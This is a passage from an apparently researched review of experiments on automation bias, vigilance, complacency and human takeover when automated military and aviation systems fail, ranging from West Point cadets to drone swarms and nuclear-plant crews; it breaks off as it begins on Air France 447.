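This is more than one-half whenever *r* is greater than *a*, so people should follow whichever source is more accurate. Suppose everyone believed the algorithm was right 70 per cent of the time. After a disagreement, someone with the public's practice accuracy should put the chance that the algorithm was right at 68 per cent and switch, while someone with the cadets' accuracy should put it at 41 per cent and keep their own answer. The two would behave differently even though neither was biased.

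The researchers answer this objection with the regression, in which the gap between the groups remains after adjusting for practice score. But the practice score is a crude measure of skill because it is based on only five pictures. If every member of the public had had a 52 per cent chance of getting each picture right, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points in their scores. The actual standard deviation was 25, so most of the differences between their scores were noise, and adjusting for a noisy score removes only part of the effect of skill. The cadets resisted wrong advice more often, but it is unclear how much of this came from military training and how much from being better at recognising aircraft.

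Knowledge of AI is another possible explanation. Cadets averaged 0.41 on an updated version of the index, compared with 0.25 for the public, which would put the cadets past the peak of the 2023 curve. The index did not predict participants' errors in the regression, but the regression included only a linear effect and might have missed a rise followed by a fall.

The comparison with the human analyst suggests that most of what the researchers recorded as automation bias was an ordinary willingness to take advice. Across all the pictures, the paper reports that the rate of changed answers among cadets was 6.5 per cent after the algorithm's advice and 6.1 per cent after the analyst's. For the public, the rates were 12.1 and 11.1 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant. The paper's summary tables give overall rates about twice as high, without an explanation, so the levels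 are uncertain.

Cadets took the adviser's record into account, changing their answer 8.5 per cent of the time when it was described as extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in training. The public made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of calibrated trust. The cadets responded sensibly to what they had been told, but the well-tested adviser was no more accurate, so the experiment could not show whether their trust would match a system's real performance.

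### What the task leaves out

Participants committed to an answer before they saw any advice. An air-defence operator usually sees the machine's label from the start and may never form an independent opinion. Because participants had already looked at the evidence, the design may understate how often people would accept a label that arrived first. The design also could not produce omission errors, because nobody had the chance to act on an aircraft that the algorithm had overlooked.

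The public were surveyed in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had made AI familiar to many students. Kahn and colleagues argue that recognising an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and that most people's understanding of AI has changed little, but the cadets' higher AI scores are probably partly due to the later date. The public sample also came from nine countries, while the cadets came from a single American academy, where 45 per cent of those invited completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit.

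The participants were also cadets rather than operators. They spent about 12 minutes on the survey, were in no danger, and had not spent hours on uneventful monitoring beforehand. They also had not used the same system every day for months, which is how a crew normally comes to trust one.

### Other experiments with military personnel

An Australian team had already run an experiment on automation bias in military trainees when Kahn and colleagues described their results as "the first experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population". *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports tests of 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024. Each trainee played the gunner of a remote-controlled weapon protecting a patrol, and watched 12 clips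 of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached. The trainees were to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips carried labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong.

Trainees were about as likely to decide correctly with a right label as with a wrong one or none, and the differences were not statistically significant. In one of the two series of clips, the object the stranger carried mattered far more. The coefficients for the sharper version of that series imply that trainees decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time when the stranger held a rifle, but only about 29 per cent when he held a camera. They shot at most of the people with cameras, and accurate labels did not noticeably restrain them. That looks more like neglect of useful advice than automation bias, although with 81 participants the estimates were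 too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

Dobos and colleagues suggest that their warning about unreliable labels may have led trainees to ignore the labels. The warning is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Skitka's students had a similar one and still followed two-thirds of the wrong instructions. The screen layout probably mattered too. Skitka's students had to look away from the aid to check a gauge, while the label in the clips sat beside the person it described, so anyone reading it was already looking at the evidence.

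A much larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), appeared in July 2026, two months after the West Point paper, so it does not affect that paper's claim to be first. According to its abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real targeting program in two experiments. Shereshevsky and his colleagues, who ran the experiments, found no automation bias. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

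A preference for human sources is algorithm aversion in the strict sense only if the software was at least as reliable as the officers. The result also does not show how carefully participants examined the software's proposals before approving them. A group can approve fewer machine-generated strikes than human-generated ones and still approve the bad ones without proper checking. The effect of extra detail is also ambiguous, because the detail may have helped participants judge the target or only reassured them.

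Before Kahn and colleagues' study, the Australian trial had tested future officers with both correct and incorrect machine labels and measured their decisions rather than their opinions. Kahn and colleagues can still claim to be the first to give a military and a civilian sample the same task and report how often each followed an algorithm's wrong advice.

### Planning missile strikes against the clock

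Planning a missile strike is harder to check by eye than these tasks, in which a person could judge the target directly or read a short summary. The engineer Mary Cummings built a simulator in which one controller supervised several Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight and could redirect them to new targets. One screen showed the missiles and targets on a map, with a time bar for launch, impact and remaining fuel, and another area helped the controller choose which missile to redirect. A test of a simple decision aid for this task found signs of automation bias, and higher levels of automation did not necessarily improve the controllers' performance.

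Before launch, a planner has to match available missiles to missions within many constraints. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues tested whether people doing this task would rely more on automation when they were short of time. Participants used the automation significantly more often under time pressure, but their general approach to solving the problem did not change significantly.

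Using the software more often is not in itself a bias. Computers are good at matching missiles to missions, and a planner who leaves that calculation to the software may have more time to consider whether the result makes sense. The hurried pilots in Mosier's 2007 study, however, checked less. To find out whether the strike planners did too, an experimenter would have to insert faulty plans and record how many the planners accepted.

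Cummings's 2006 article, *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, treats the degree of automation in decision support software as an ethical choice as well as a technical one. Dobos and colleagues draw on it for the idea of "moral buffering", in which people let a machine decide partly to spare themselves guilt if the decision goes badly. A survey about recognising aircraft would hardly provoke this motive, because nobody dies if the answer is wrong.

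### Trust that officers report

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about their trust in AI. Each officer read nine short descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology in a large war against a peer adversary, and rated their trust in it on a five-point scale. Lushenko randomly varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, precision, degree of autonomy and regulator, and the number of civilians killed. This method, called a conjoint survey, lets researchers estimate how much each feature contributes to an overall judgement.

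On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when humans and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. Officers trusted systems that gathered intelligence more than those that carried out strikes, and international regulation also raised their trust. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, with trust falling to 0.47 when deaths were highest. One officer wrote that they would never fully trust AI, no matter how good it was.

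These preferences are reasonable, but they are weak evidence of how the same officers would act when operating such a system. The descriptions included the outcome, such as how many civilians died and how many soldiers were saved, which an operator does not know when deciding whether to accept a recommendation. The ratings therefore show what kind of weapon senior officers would want their forces to have. Lushenko also applies them to strategic-level deliberations, which is a large extrapolation from a question about a technology in use on the battlefield.

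Officers' stated trust in a weapon is also a poor guide to whether they will approve its use. Lushenko (2023) reported that officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced weapons they do not trust. They may do so under orders, because the enemy has similar weapons, or because the alternatives seem worse.

The West Point study tests this more directly because the cadets both answered questions about AI and made decisions with it. Their average trust in AI was 0.61, compared with 0.59 for the public, but they followed the algorithm's wrong advice less than half as often. Trust also did not predict these errors in the regression. In the nine-country survey, people who trusted AI more changed their answers more often, especially when the algorithm had been tested extensively. Attitudes toward AI seem somewhat related to whether people take advice in general, but on this evidence they do not predict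 who will accept bad advice.

### The Air Force's battle-management trials

The US Air Force has been testing AI on a faster and more complicated job in a series of exercises called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Military operators work with software that proposes courses of action, such as which forces to send against which threat. Henley (2025), in *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy*, reports that in the second exercise machines made recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams without them. According to DefenseScoop, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with error rates similar to people's. About 70 per cent of one program's recommendations were valid, and a single correction to the algorithm would have raised that to more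 than 90 per cent.

The third exercise took place in Las Vegas in September 2025. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the software was up to 90 per cent faster than traditional methods and that 97 per cent of the best system's options were viable and tactically valid. People working without the software took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options met that standard. The comparison somewhat favours the software because it sets the best system against the human average, but even a much weaker system would have done better than the people.

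These figures measure the software's output but not how operators judged it. The U.S. Air Force's *Human machine teaming in battle management* presents the large number of options as an advantage, because commanders can explore many of them and keep several open. But 6,000 solutions to 20 problems is about 300 each, far more than a person can examine in a few minutes. The programs in the second exercise also ranked their solutions, so a hurried operator would probably look mainly at the top few, much as the busy airline pilots did in the 2015 experiment.

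An operator who accepted every proposal from the 97 per cent system would, on average, do far better than one who planned alone. As with Skitka's students, relying on the system is therefore reasonable, but it is unclear whether a person can catch the remaining 3 per cent. Planners whose own options are viable only half the time may be poor judges of a machine's options, although spotting a flaw in a finished plan is often easier than writing a good one. The Air Force could test this by planting plans with known faults among the recommendations and counting how many the operators approve, with and without a time limit.

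## Watching for rare failures in reliable automation

An operator whose system is right 97 per cent of the time has to find rare mistakes among many correct outputs. People do this badly for two reasons. First, they detect fewer rare signals as a long watch goes on, even when watching is their only job, a decline psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*. Second, people doing several jobs at once tend to become complacent about a steadily reliable system. A shorter watch should reduce the vigilance decrement, but it may do little to prevent complacency in a busy pilot, who can begin to neglect an automated gauge within about 20 minutes.

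### Long, quiet watches

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force worried that radar operators on anti-submarine patrols were missing contacts, so Norman Mackworth devised a simplified version of their task. Participants watched a pointer move round a blank clock face in regular one-second steps. The pointer jumped two steps at once twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, and participants had to press a key each time. Mackworth reported in 1948 that they missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour of a two-hour watch and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that.

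Most of the decline therefore came early, and performance then roughly levelled off. The half-hour limit that Bainbridge took from this work marks when the decline becomes noticeable, but watchers still catch most signals long after that.

Grier (2003) cites evidence that lapses in monitoring come from depleted mental resources rather than boredom, because holding attention on an uneventful display is hard work. People become more restless, tired and sleepy over such a watch, and some get headaches. If this account is right, an operator watching a quiet screen is not resting, and a commander who assigns extra duties to keep the operator alert may make these lapses worse.

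A fall in detections can also have two causes. Watchers may become less able to tell a signal from the background, or they may see it as well as before but become more reluctant to report it because they have learned that signals are rare. Counting false alarms helps to distinguish these causes, since a reluctant watcher reports fewer false signals as well as fewer real ones. Rest should help a watcher who can no longer see the difference, while a reluctant watcher may need only a reminder of the consequences of missing a signal.

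### A steady system among other tasks

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied people who monitored automation while doing other tasks. In two experiments, 40 participants used a desktop flight simulation in 30-minute sessions. They kept a marker on target and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system watched for and corrected malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunction the automation missed.

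Prinzel (2002), in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, held the automation's reliability constant for two groups. The automation corrected 56.25 per cent of malfunctions (9 in 16) for one group and 87.5 per cent (14 in 16) for the other. For the rest, its reliability switched between these two levels every ten minutes.

Participants whose automation had constant reliability caught about 33 per cent of the malfunctions it missed, compared with about 82 per cent for those whose automation varied in reliability. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. When participants only had to monitor, they caught failures very efficiently and the automation's reliability made no difference, so time spent monitoring cannot explain the gap.

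Both groups used automation with constant reliability, and the group with the less reliable system did about as badly as the other. This is odd because the less reliable system failed to correct nearly half of all malfunctions, so anyone who had learned this and adjusted should have watched the gauges closely. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that the consistency of the automation's reliability mattered more than its level.

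Prinzel explains this with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", in which people accept a first impression without examining it and keep acting on it even once it matters. A system whose reliability alternates gives them a reason to revise that impression every ten minutes, which a system with constant reliability never does. The explanation fits the data, but the experiment did not test it, because it recorded detections and not impressions. The data do show that frequent failures are not enough to keep people alert, since the 56 per cent group met them throughout.

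In 1989 Richard Thackray and Mark Touchstone gave people a simulated air-traffic task with an aid that failed twice in two hours. Participants responded slowly to the first failure but faster to the second, and Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that they coped because they had only one task. In 1997 Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the automated gauges from the edge of view to the centre of the screen. Monitoring was still poor when reliability was constant, so the gauges' earlier position was evidently not the cause.

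In the 1993 experiment, even the better automation missed about one malfunction in eight. Real systems fail far less often. *Near-Perfect Automation* (Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues, 2021), whose authors were mostly at the US Naval Research Laboratory, reports an experiment closer to real conditions. Its 73 participants supervised three automated search feeds for 40 minutes, during which the automation made only two mistakes, overlooking one target and raising one false alarm. Only 34 per cent of participants noticed the overlooked target, while 67 per cent noticed the false alarm.

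A false alarm draws the operator's attention to the mistake, but a missed target leaves the screen looking normal. In an air-defence battery, the corresponding danger is an incoming missile that the system never labels as hostile.

Participants who missed the system's mistakes came to trust it more, while those who noticed them came to trust it less. As far as the first group knew, they had watched the system work perfectly for 40 minutes. Experience can therefore make the people who monitor worst more trusting, so a veteran's confidence in a system is poor evidence that it has not failed while they were monitoring it.

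### The case for looking less often

In 1987 a Northwest Airlines jet crashed on take-off from Detroit, killing 154 people on board. The crew had not extended the flaps and slats, the wing surfaces that provide extra lift at low speed, and the system that should have warned them was not working. Prinzel attributes the accident partly to complacent reliance on automation. But investigators find such reliance only when it ends badly, and a crew that skipped the same check with a working warning would have landed safely. Judging whether a crew was complacent therefore requires knowing how often it should have checked.

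That was easy to judge in Detroit, because the check was part of a standard checklist, took little time and protected everyone on board. It is much harder to judge for one gauge among many. Checking is worthwhile when *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*, and for a busy person *c* is mostly what they fail to see elsewhere while they look. Suppose a fault stays visible on a gauge for ten seconds. Someone who looks every ten seconds will catch every fault, and someone who looks every 30 seconds will catch about a third of them. The slower schedule is a mistake only if the person could have looked more often without neglecting something more important. The core of the objection that Moray and others raised against the complacency experiments is that a low detection rate may result from a sensible division of attention.

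*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to supply the missing standard for a flight simulation of this kind. It assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and finds the one with the lowest penalty. The best schedule was the same however reliable the automation was. That makes sense if the aim is to catch every fault, because the right interval between checks then depends on how long a fault stays visible, not on how many faults there are.

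People in earlier experiments who had constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than this standard. But they became more efficient over time, which the article treats as evidence against complacency, since people who were growing complacent should have got worse. This argument counts against the idea that attention declines as trust builds, but it does not rule out that participants checked too little, because monitoring can improve and still be inefficient.

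*Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) reports an eye-tracking study in which 96 people monitored three automated displays that were 70, 85 and 95 per cent reliable. They divided their gaze about equally among the three and caught failures at a similar rate on each. They overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, and did worse when the workload was high.

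Whether these people divided their attention well depends on the standard. If people should check less reliable displays more often, they neglected the 70 per cent display. If the best schedule ignores reliability, as the sampling model holds, an equal division was about right. The gaze recordings cannot establish which standard is correct, or show what a person took in. Manzey found that people could look at the evidence of a fault and still miss it.

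Sato, Chancey and Yamani (2025), in *Automation to Autonomy*, followed 75 people through three sessions with a warning system that was right 70 per cent of the time. Participants' trust in its performance rose from session to session, and they looked at the gauges less. Whether the researchers called the system "automation" or "autonomy" made no difference. Sato and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure can help people calibrate their trust. That may be true of what participants believed, but they checked the gauges less even though the system was still wrong 30 per cent of the time.

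The 1993 experiment can test the objection more fully than either side has used it to. Participants whose automation alternated in reliability had the same tasks as the others and an average reliability of about 72 per cent, between the two constant levels, yet they caught more than twice as many failures. If the constant groups were already dividing their attention in the best way, the alternating group must have done worse at steering or fuel management as a result of catching more failures. If it did just as well at those tasks, the constant groups could have checked the automation more often without doing worse elsewhere, and it is fair to call them complacent.

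### One person and several vehicles

Dividing attention becomes the whole job when one person supervises several uncrewed vehicles. Roboticists estimate how many a person can handle with a figure called *fan-out*:

fan-out = *N* / (*I* + *W*) + 1.

Here *N* is the neglect time, or how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention, and *I* is the interaction time, or how long it then needs the operator. *W* is the waiting time, or how long a vehicle needs help while the operator is busy elsewhere or has not noticed. While one vehicle runs by itself, the operator can serve *N* / (*I* + *W*) others, and the "+ 1" counts the vehicle running by itself.

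If a drone can fly unattended for 50 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of instructions, one operator can manage 50 / 10 + 1 = 6 such drones, provided none has to wait. If each drone also waits 15 seconds, the number falls to 50 / (10 + 15) + 1 = 3, even though the drones are as capable and the operator types as fast as before. A display that immediately shows which drone needs help could therefore help as much as a better autopilot.

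The estimate is an average, and it assumes that the vehicles need help one at a time. Jamming, sudden bad weather or a flaw in shared software can disable all of them at once. Suppose six drones need help at the same moment, each takes 10 seconds to fix, and a drone will crash if left unattended for 15 seconds. The operator would reach one immediately and another after 10 seconds but lose the other four, and would still lose one if there were only three drones.

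Fan-out also assumes that a vehicle in trouble will signal it. An operator supervising the maximum of six drones spends all their time answering requests and has none left to look at a drone that reports no problem but is photographing the wrong street. If the operator adds a two-second check of each drone to every interaction, the maximum falls from six to five. The formula also omits the time needed to remember what a drone was doing, and the time needed for a decision to fire, which may take far longer than a change of course. Fan-out is best understood as an upper limit, since a person who checks the vehicles properly can supervise fewer.

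### A swarm of 100 robots

Fan-out is less restrictive if the operator directs groups of robots. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* Their evidence comes from a field exercise in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. It was the last in OFFSET, a programme on urban swarms run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Small drones and ground robots searched a mock town for a high-value target while simulated enemies disabled many of them.

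One "swarm commander" at a time gave the orders, wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town. When the commander ordered surveillance of a building, software chose suitable vehicles nearby. The vehicles planned their own routes, and drones with low batteries could hand over to replacements. Much of the mission followed a plan that the commander released in phases. engineers.scot's *Swarm of more than 100 drones controlled by one person* (2024) quotes Adams comparing the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments.

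To measure workload, the team recorded data such as heart-rate variability, posture and background noise. Neural networks estimated the commander's cognitive, auditory and physical load from these data every five seconds. The team estimated speech load from voice recordings and took visual load from an existing model of a similar job. It then combined all five loads into a score, with overload starting at 60 and underload below 25. The commanders also rated their own workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes.

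Only 3.2 per cent of the 12,181 usable estimates were in the overload range, which is about half an hour out of 17 hours at one estimate every five seconds. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes commanders as crossing the threshold "frequently". Both can be true if overload came in short spells, and Adams says in Mobility Engineering Tech's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* that it lasted only a few minutes at a time. Ten spells of about three minutes, for example, would add up to half an hour.

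The trial is good evidence that one trained person can direct a very large group of robots through a real mission in wind and difficult temperatures. It is weaker evidence about ordinary soldiers, because its only two commanders had both helped to develop the system and used its interface for three to eight hours a week. The neural networks were trained on a different task, a simulation of supervising a remotely piloted aircraft. The team also did not measure visual load directly, although a commander in a headset relies mainly on vision.

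The trial also provides little evidence about how well commanders catch rare failures. When a tactic failed, a synthetic voice announced it, and when a vehicle was disabled, its icon changed. The "enemies", "civilians" and "intelligence" were printed codes that the robots looked up in a table, so the commander never had to consider whether a robot had mistaken a civilian for an enemy. A test of monitoring would need errors that the system does not announce. The organisers could, for example, have a few drones report a building as searched when they had seen only one side of it, and count how many of these reports the commander questioned.

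"One person" also needs qualifying, because other people swapped batteries during the missions and someone walked through the launch area to revive disabled drones. In a statement from Oregon State University, Adams called the research a first step and not "a final solution". *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET swarm, whose human team had five roles. The swarm commander followed the situation but gave the vehicles no direct orders. An operator turned the plan into tactics, a "swarm health engineer" watched the network and the condition of individual robots, and the other two roles covered work in the field. The search for faults therefore went to somebody with no other main task, an arrangement that the results of the 1993 experiment would support.

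### Pilots with uncrewed wingmen

A fighter pilot who directs collaborative combat aircraft supervises far fewer vehicles than a swarm commander but also has to fly, navigate and fight. Participants in the 1993 experiment similarly had to do manual tasks while monitoring a mostly reliable machine. Anania, Atkinson and colleagues (2020) cite that experiment in *Considerations for Adapting Training Technologies for Manned-Unmanned Teaming Operations* when they warn that naval aviators could put too much trust in uncrewed teammates. They infer this from the civilian finding and did not test it themselves.

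In October 2025 the pilot of an F-22 fighter used a tablet to direct an MQ-20 drone during a flight over Nevada. Such a demonstration shows that the radio link and controls work, but it is not designed to test whether the pilot would notice the drone drifting towards the wrong target during a dogfight.

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, gave 17 active-duty military aviators a later version of the same kind of multitasking simulation. The aviators could use automation for four subtasks, and it was 70 or 90 per cent reliable. Their scores rose by about one point for every additional 10 per cent of the time they left the automation on, but they did not find the work any easier.

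Ranes and colleagues found that aviators' stated trust in automation did not predict how much they used it. Workload predicted use better, with aviators accepting more of the system's prompts to switch on automation when the load was high. If pilots do the same in combat, they will delegate the most to their autonomous wingmen when they have the least attention left for checking them. This is an inference, because the study examined when aviators used the automation, and a pilot can use it heavily and still catch its mistakes. The study also had only 17 participants, so it is not strong evidence that trust and use are unrelated.

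A direct test would be a simulated air battle in which an automated wingman occasionally makes an error without an alert. The researchers would record how many of these errors pilots catch and how well they fly in the meantime. The researchers should also vary the error rate, because a wingman that fails every few minutes would keep pilots more alert than one that fails once a month.

### Military watches and the laboratory

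Soldiers who watch automation do so under very different conditions, and each kind of watch has its own nearest equivalent among the experiments.

| Military watch | Typical demands | Nearest experiment | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-defence screen in a quiet sector | Hours with few or no threats | Mackworth's clock | Other crew members may see the same tracks |
| Drone crew observing one building | Long stretches of uneventful video | Mackworth's clock | Crew and analysts share the watching |
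| Fighter pilot with uncrewed wingmen | Flying, fighting and supervising at once | Parasuraman and colleagues' flight simulation | An enemy is trying to cause failures |
| Swarm commander | Frequent orders and spoken alerts | Adams and colleagues' field exercise | Real targets do not carry printed codes |
| Targeting cell | A steady queue of proposed targets | Neither kind of monitoring experiment | Staff have to judge each case, not wait for a signal |

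The rows describe typical hours, but a unit can move from one kind of watch to another within seconds. An air-defence crew may spend a night in front of a nearly empty screen and then face a dozen tracks at once. By then the quiet hours would have worn down the crew's attention, and they would have little time to check the automation's labels. Experiments usually hold the workload steady or vary it within a short session, so they probably understate this problem. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), a review for the US Army, treats both too much and too little work as hazards for military aircrew.

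A shared watch is more likely to catch a failure if the watchers work independently, but crew members seldom do. If each person had a 34 per cent chance of noticing an overlooked target, as in Foroughi and colleagues' experiment, three people watching independently would have a 71 per cent chance that at least one of them noticed. In practice, crew members often look at the same processed picture, from which the same target is missing, and each may assume that somebody else is checking. Skitka's pairs of students did no better than students working alone. A second watcher is likely to help most if they have a different source of information, such as the raw radar return or a radio link to a neighbouring unit, and no duty more urgent than monitoring it.

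## Taking over when automation fails

A watcher who spots a failure still has to fix it. Recovery takes four steps: noticing that something is wrong, diagnosing the fault, choosing a response and carrying it out. It succeeds only if the steps together take less than the time available:

*t*(notice) + *t*(diagnose) + *t*(choose) + *t*(act) < *T*.

Here *T* runs from the start of the failure to the last moment when anyone can prevent the harm. A fault that sets off no alarm can therefore use up most of *T* before anyone responds. The time to act includes the machine's delay, such as the seconds a heavy drone needs to turn after it receives a command.

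Two hypothetical cases show how much time operators might have to take over. In the first, false satellite-navigation signals turn a surveillance drone towards a border 12 kilometres away. Flying at 120 kilometres an hour, it will cross in six minutes. In the second, an air-defence battery in automatic mode has fired at a friendly jet, and the missile will reach the jet in 20 seconds unless the battery's crew destroys the missile in flight.

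| Step (illustrative times) | Drone drifting towards a border | Missile flying towards a friendly jet |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 120 s: the video does not match the map | 6 s: the pilot calls on the radio |
| Diagnose | 90 s | 9 s |
| Choose | 30 s | 3 s |
| Act | 30 s, including the turn | 3 s |
| Total | 270 s | 21 s |
| Time available | 360 s | 20 s |

The drone crew has a minute and a half to spare and would still succeed if it took three minutes to notice the problem. The battery crew is a second late. It would save far more time by destroying the missile at the first doubt and investigating afterwards, which would take 12 seconds, but a crew with that habit would also spare some real attackers. Such delays happen in combat. In 2024, the USS Gettysburg's carrier group was slow to cease fire.

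### Losing the picture

In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how watching a machine affects the person who has to take over from it. Participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions by applying rules, and had varying amounts of control over it. When the program failed, people who had left the decisions to it took longer to decide for themselves. They also had poorer *situation awareness*: knowing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Their understanding of the situation suffered more than their knowledge of the basic facts.

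Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of lost awareness was the change from active to passive processing, since people understand a situation better when they have to make decisions about it. Participants who kept more control lost less awareness. If this explanation is right, even an alert watcher may be a poor replacement for the machine, and shorter watches will not fully solve the problem.

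Endsley and David Kaber compared more ways of dividing work between people and machines in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). In normal operation, performance improved most when the machine carried out the actions, but no longer doing this themselves made people worse at recovering when the automation failed.

*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) tested a similar division in a simulated targeting task with 12 professional pilots. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target and the pilot controlled the weapon's release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task in this condition than under full automation. The result suggests that leaving the final decision to pilots keeps them alert, although responding quickly while the automation works is different from recovering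 after it fails.

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of the work within a stage or took over later stages, such as choosing and carrying out actions. They calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1, between the degree of automation and several outcomes.

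| Outcome | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Subjective workload | −0.24 |

Wickens calls this pattern the *lumberjack effect*, because taller trees fall harder. The correlation for performance after a failure was much stronger, at −0.90, in experiments that compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also chose the action. In a battery, this is the difference between labelling tracks and recommending which to engage. However, that figure seems to rest on only two experiments, both from Dietrich Manzey's laboratory in Berlin. The correlations also describe how consistently the outcomes rose or fell, not by how much.

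In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students directed simulated air traffic and had to keep aircraft apart. For half of them, the automation highlighted pairs of aircraft that might conflict, and for the rest, it resolved the conflicts itself by sending one aircraft higher. Both versions missed the same six conflicts out of 30. Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts, but the share they resolved did not differ significantly from the other group's.

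Twelve seconds would hardly matter to the drone crew in the illustration, but would take up more than half of the battery crew's time. When the students' workload was one point above their own average on a ten-point scale, their odds of resolving a missed conflict fell by a factor of about 1.75. They did better when their trust was above their own average, but an earlier experiment by the same research group found that rising trust slowed people down, so trust is a poor guide to who will recover well.

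### The dispute over nuclear plant crews

Most of these participants were students doing simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same trade-off among licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews ran test procedures on the plant's pressure-relief system, manually or with one of three degrees of computer support. A valve then failed to close. Awareness rose with the degree of automation, and crews with more automation handled the failure no worse than those with less.

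Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues reply in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment tested the wrong kind of failure. The valve stuck, but the support system kept working, so the crews never had to manage without it. A system that helps people follow a procedure may well help them find a stuck valve. To test the trade-off, the experimenters would have had to switch the support off without warning or make it recommend a wrong step.

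The measure of awareness is also open to doubt, because the crews rated how important various readings were, and an experienced operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The operators' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop. The study also did not measure routine performance, which is half of the supposed trade-off. With only eight crews, it could easily have missed an effect of the size that Griffiths and colleagues found with 204 students.

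Jamieson and Skraaning also have a broader objection that a better experiment would not remove. They believe that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can predict from laboratory averages. That is a good reason to test each system with its real crews, but it also limits what we can conclude from their own result about a missile battery or a drone.

The disagreement is therefore mainly about what "automation failure" means. If equipment breaks while its automation keeps working, more automation may help the crew. But if the automation stops or gives wrong advice, the laboratory evidence predicts a slower recovery, and the plant study does not contradict it. A jammed radar in an air-defence battery could cause either kind of failure. The software might report that it had lost the track, which would be better for the crew, or it might keep labelling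 tracks from bad data.

### Fading skill and startle

Bainbridge expected operators to lose their manual skill through lack of practice. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested this in 2014 by taking automation away from 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots still scanned their instruments and handled the controls fairly well, even those who seldom did so at work. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step and recognising instrument failures.

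On this evidence, skill at the second step in the budget fades sooner than skill at the fourth. A pilot who has practised only hand-flying may recover control smoothly but still be wrong about the fault. However, the study was small, and airline pilots start with thousands of hours of experience, whereas a drone operator who learned on an automated system may never have developed manual skill.

People also need time to get over the shock. *Startle* is a reflex response to a sudden, intense event such as a loud alarm, and it usually passes within seconds. *Surprise* comes from a mismatch between events and expectations, and it can last until the person finds a new explanation. In 2017 Annemarie Landman and others had 20 airline pilots recover from a stall in a simulator, both when they expected it and when they did not. When surprised, the pilots had more difficulty following the correct procedure,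 even though they had practised it shortly before. Performance in a scheduled test therefore probably overstates how well a crew will recover in service, and failure training has the same problem.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Less than four and a half minutes earlier, it had been cruising at 35,000 feet (AeroSafety World, 2012). The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. France's air-accident bureau, the BEA, reconstructed the flight from the aircraft's recorders in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

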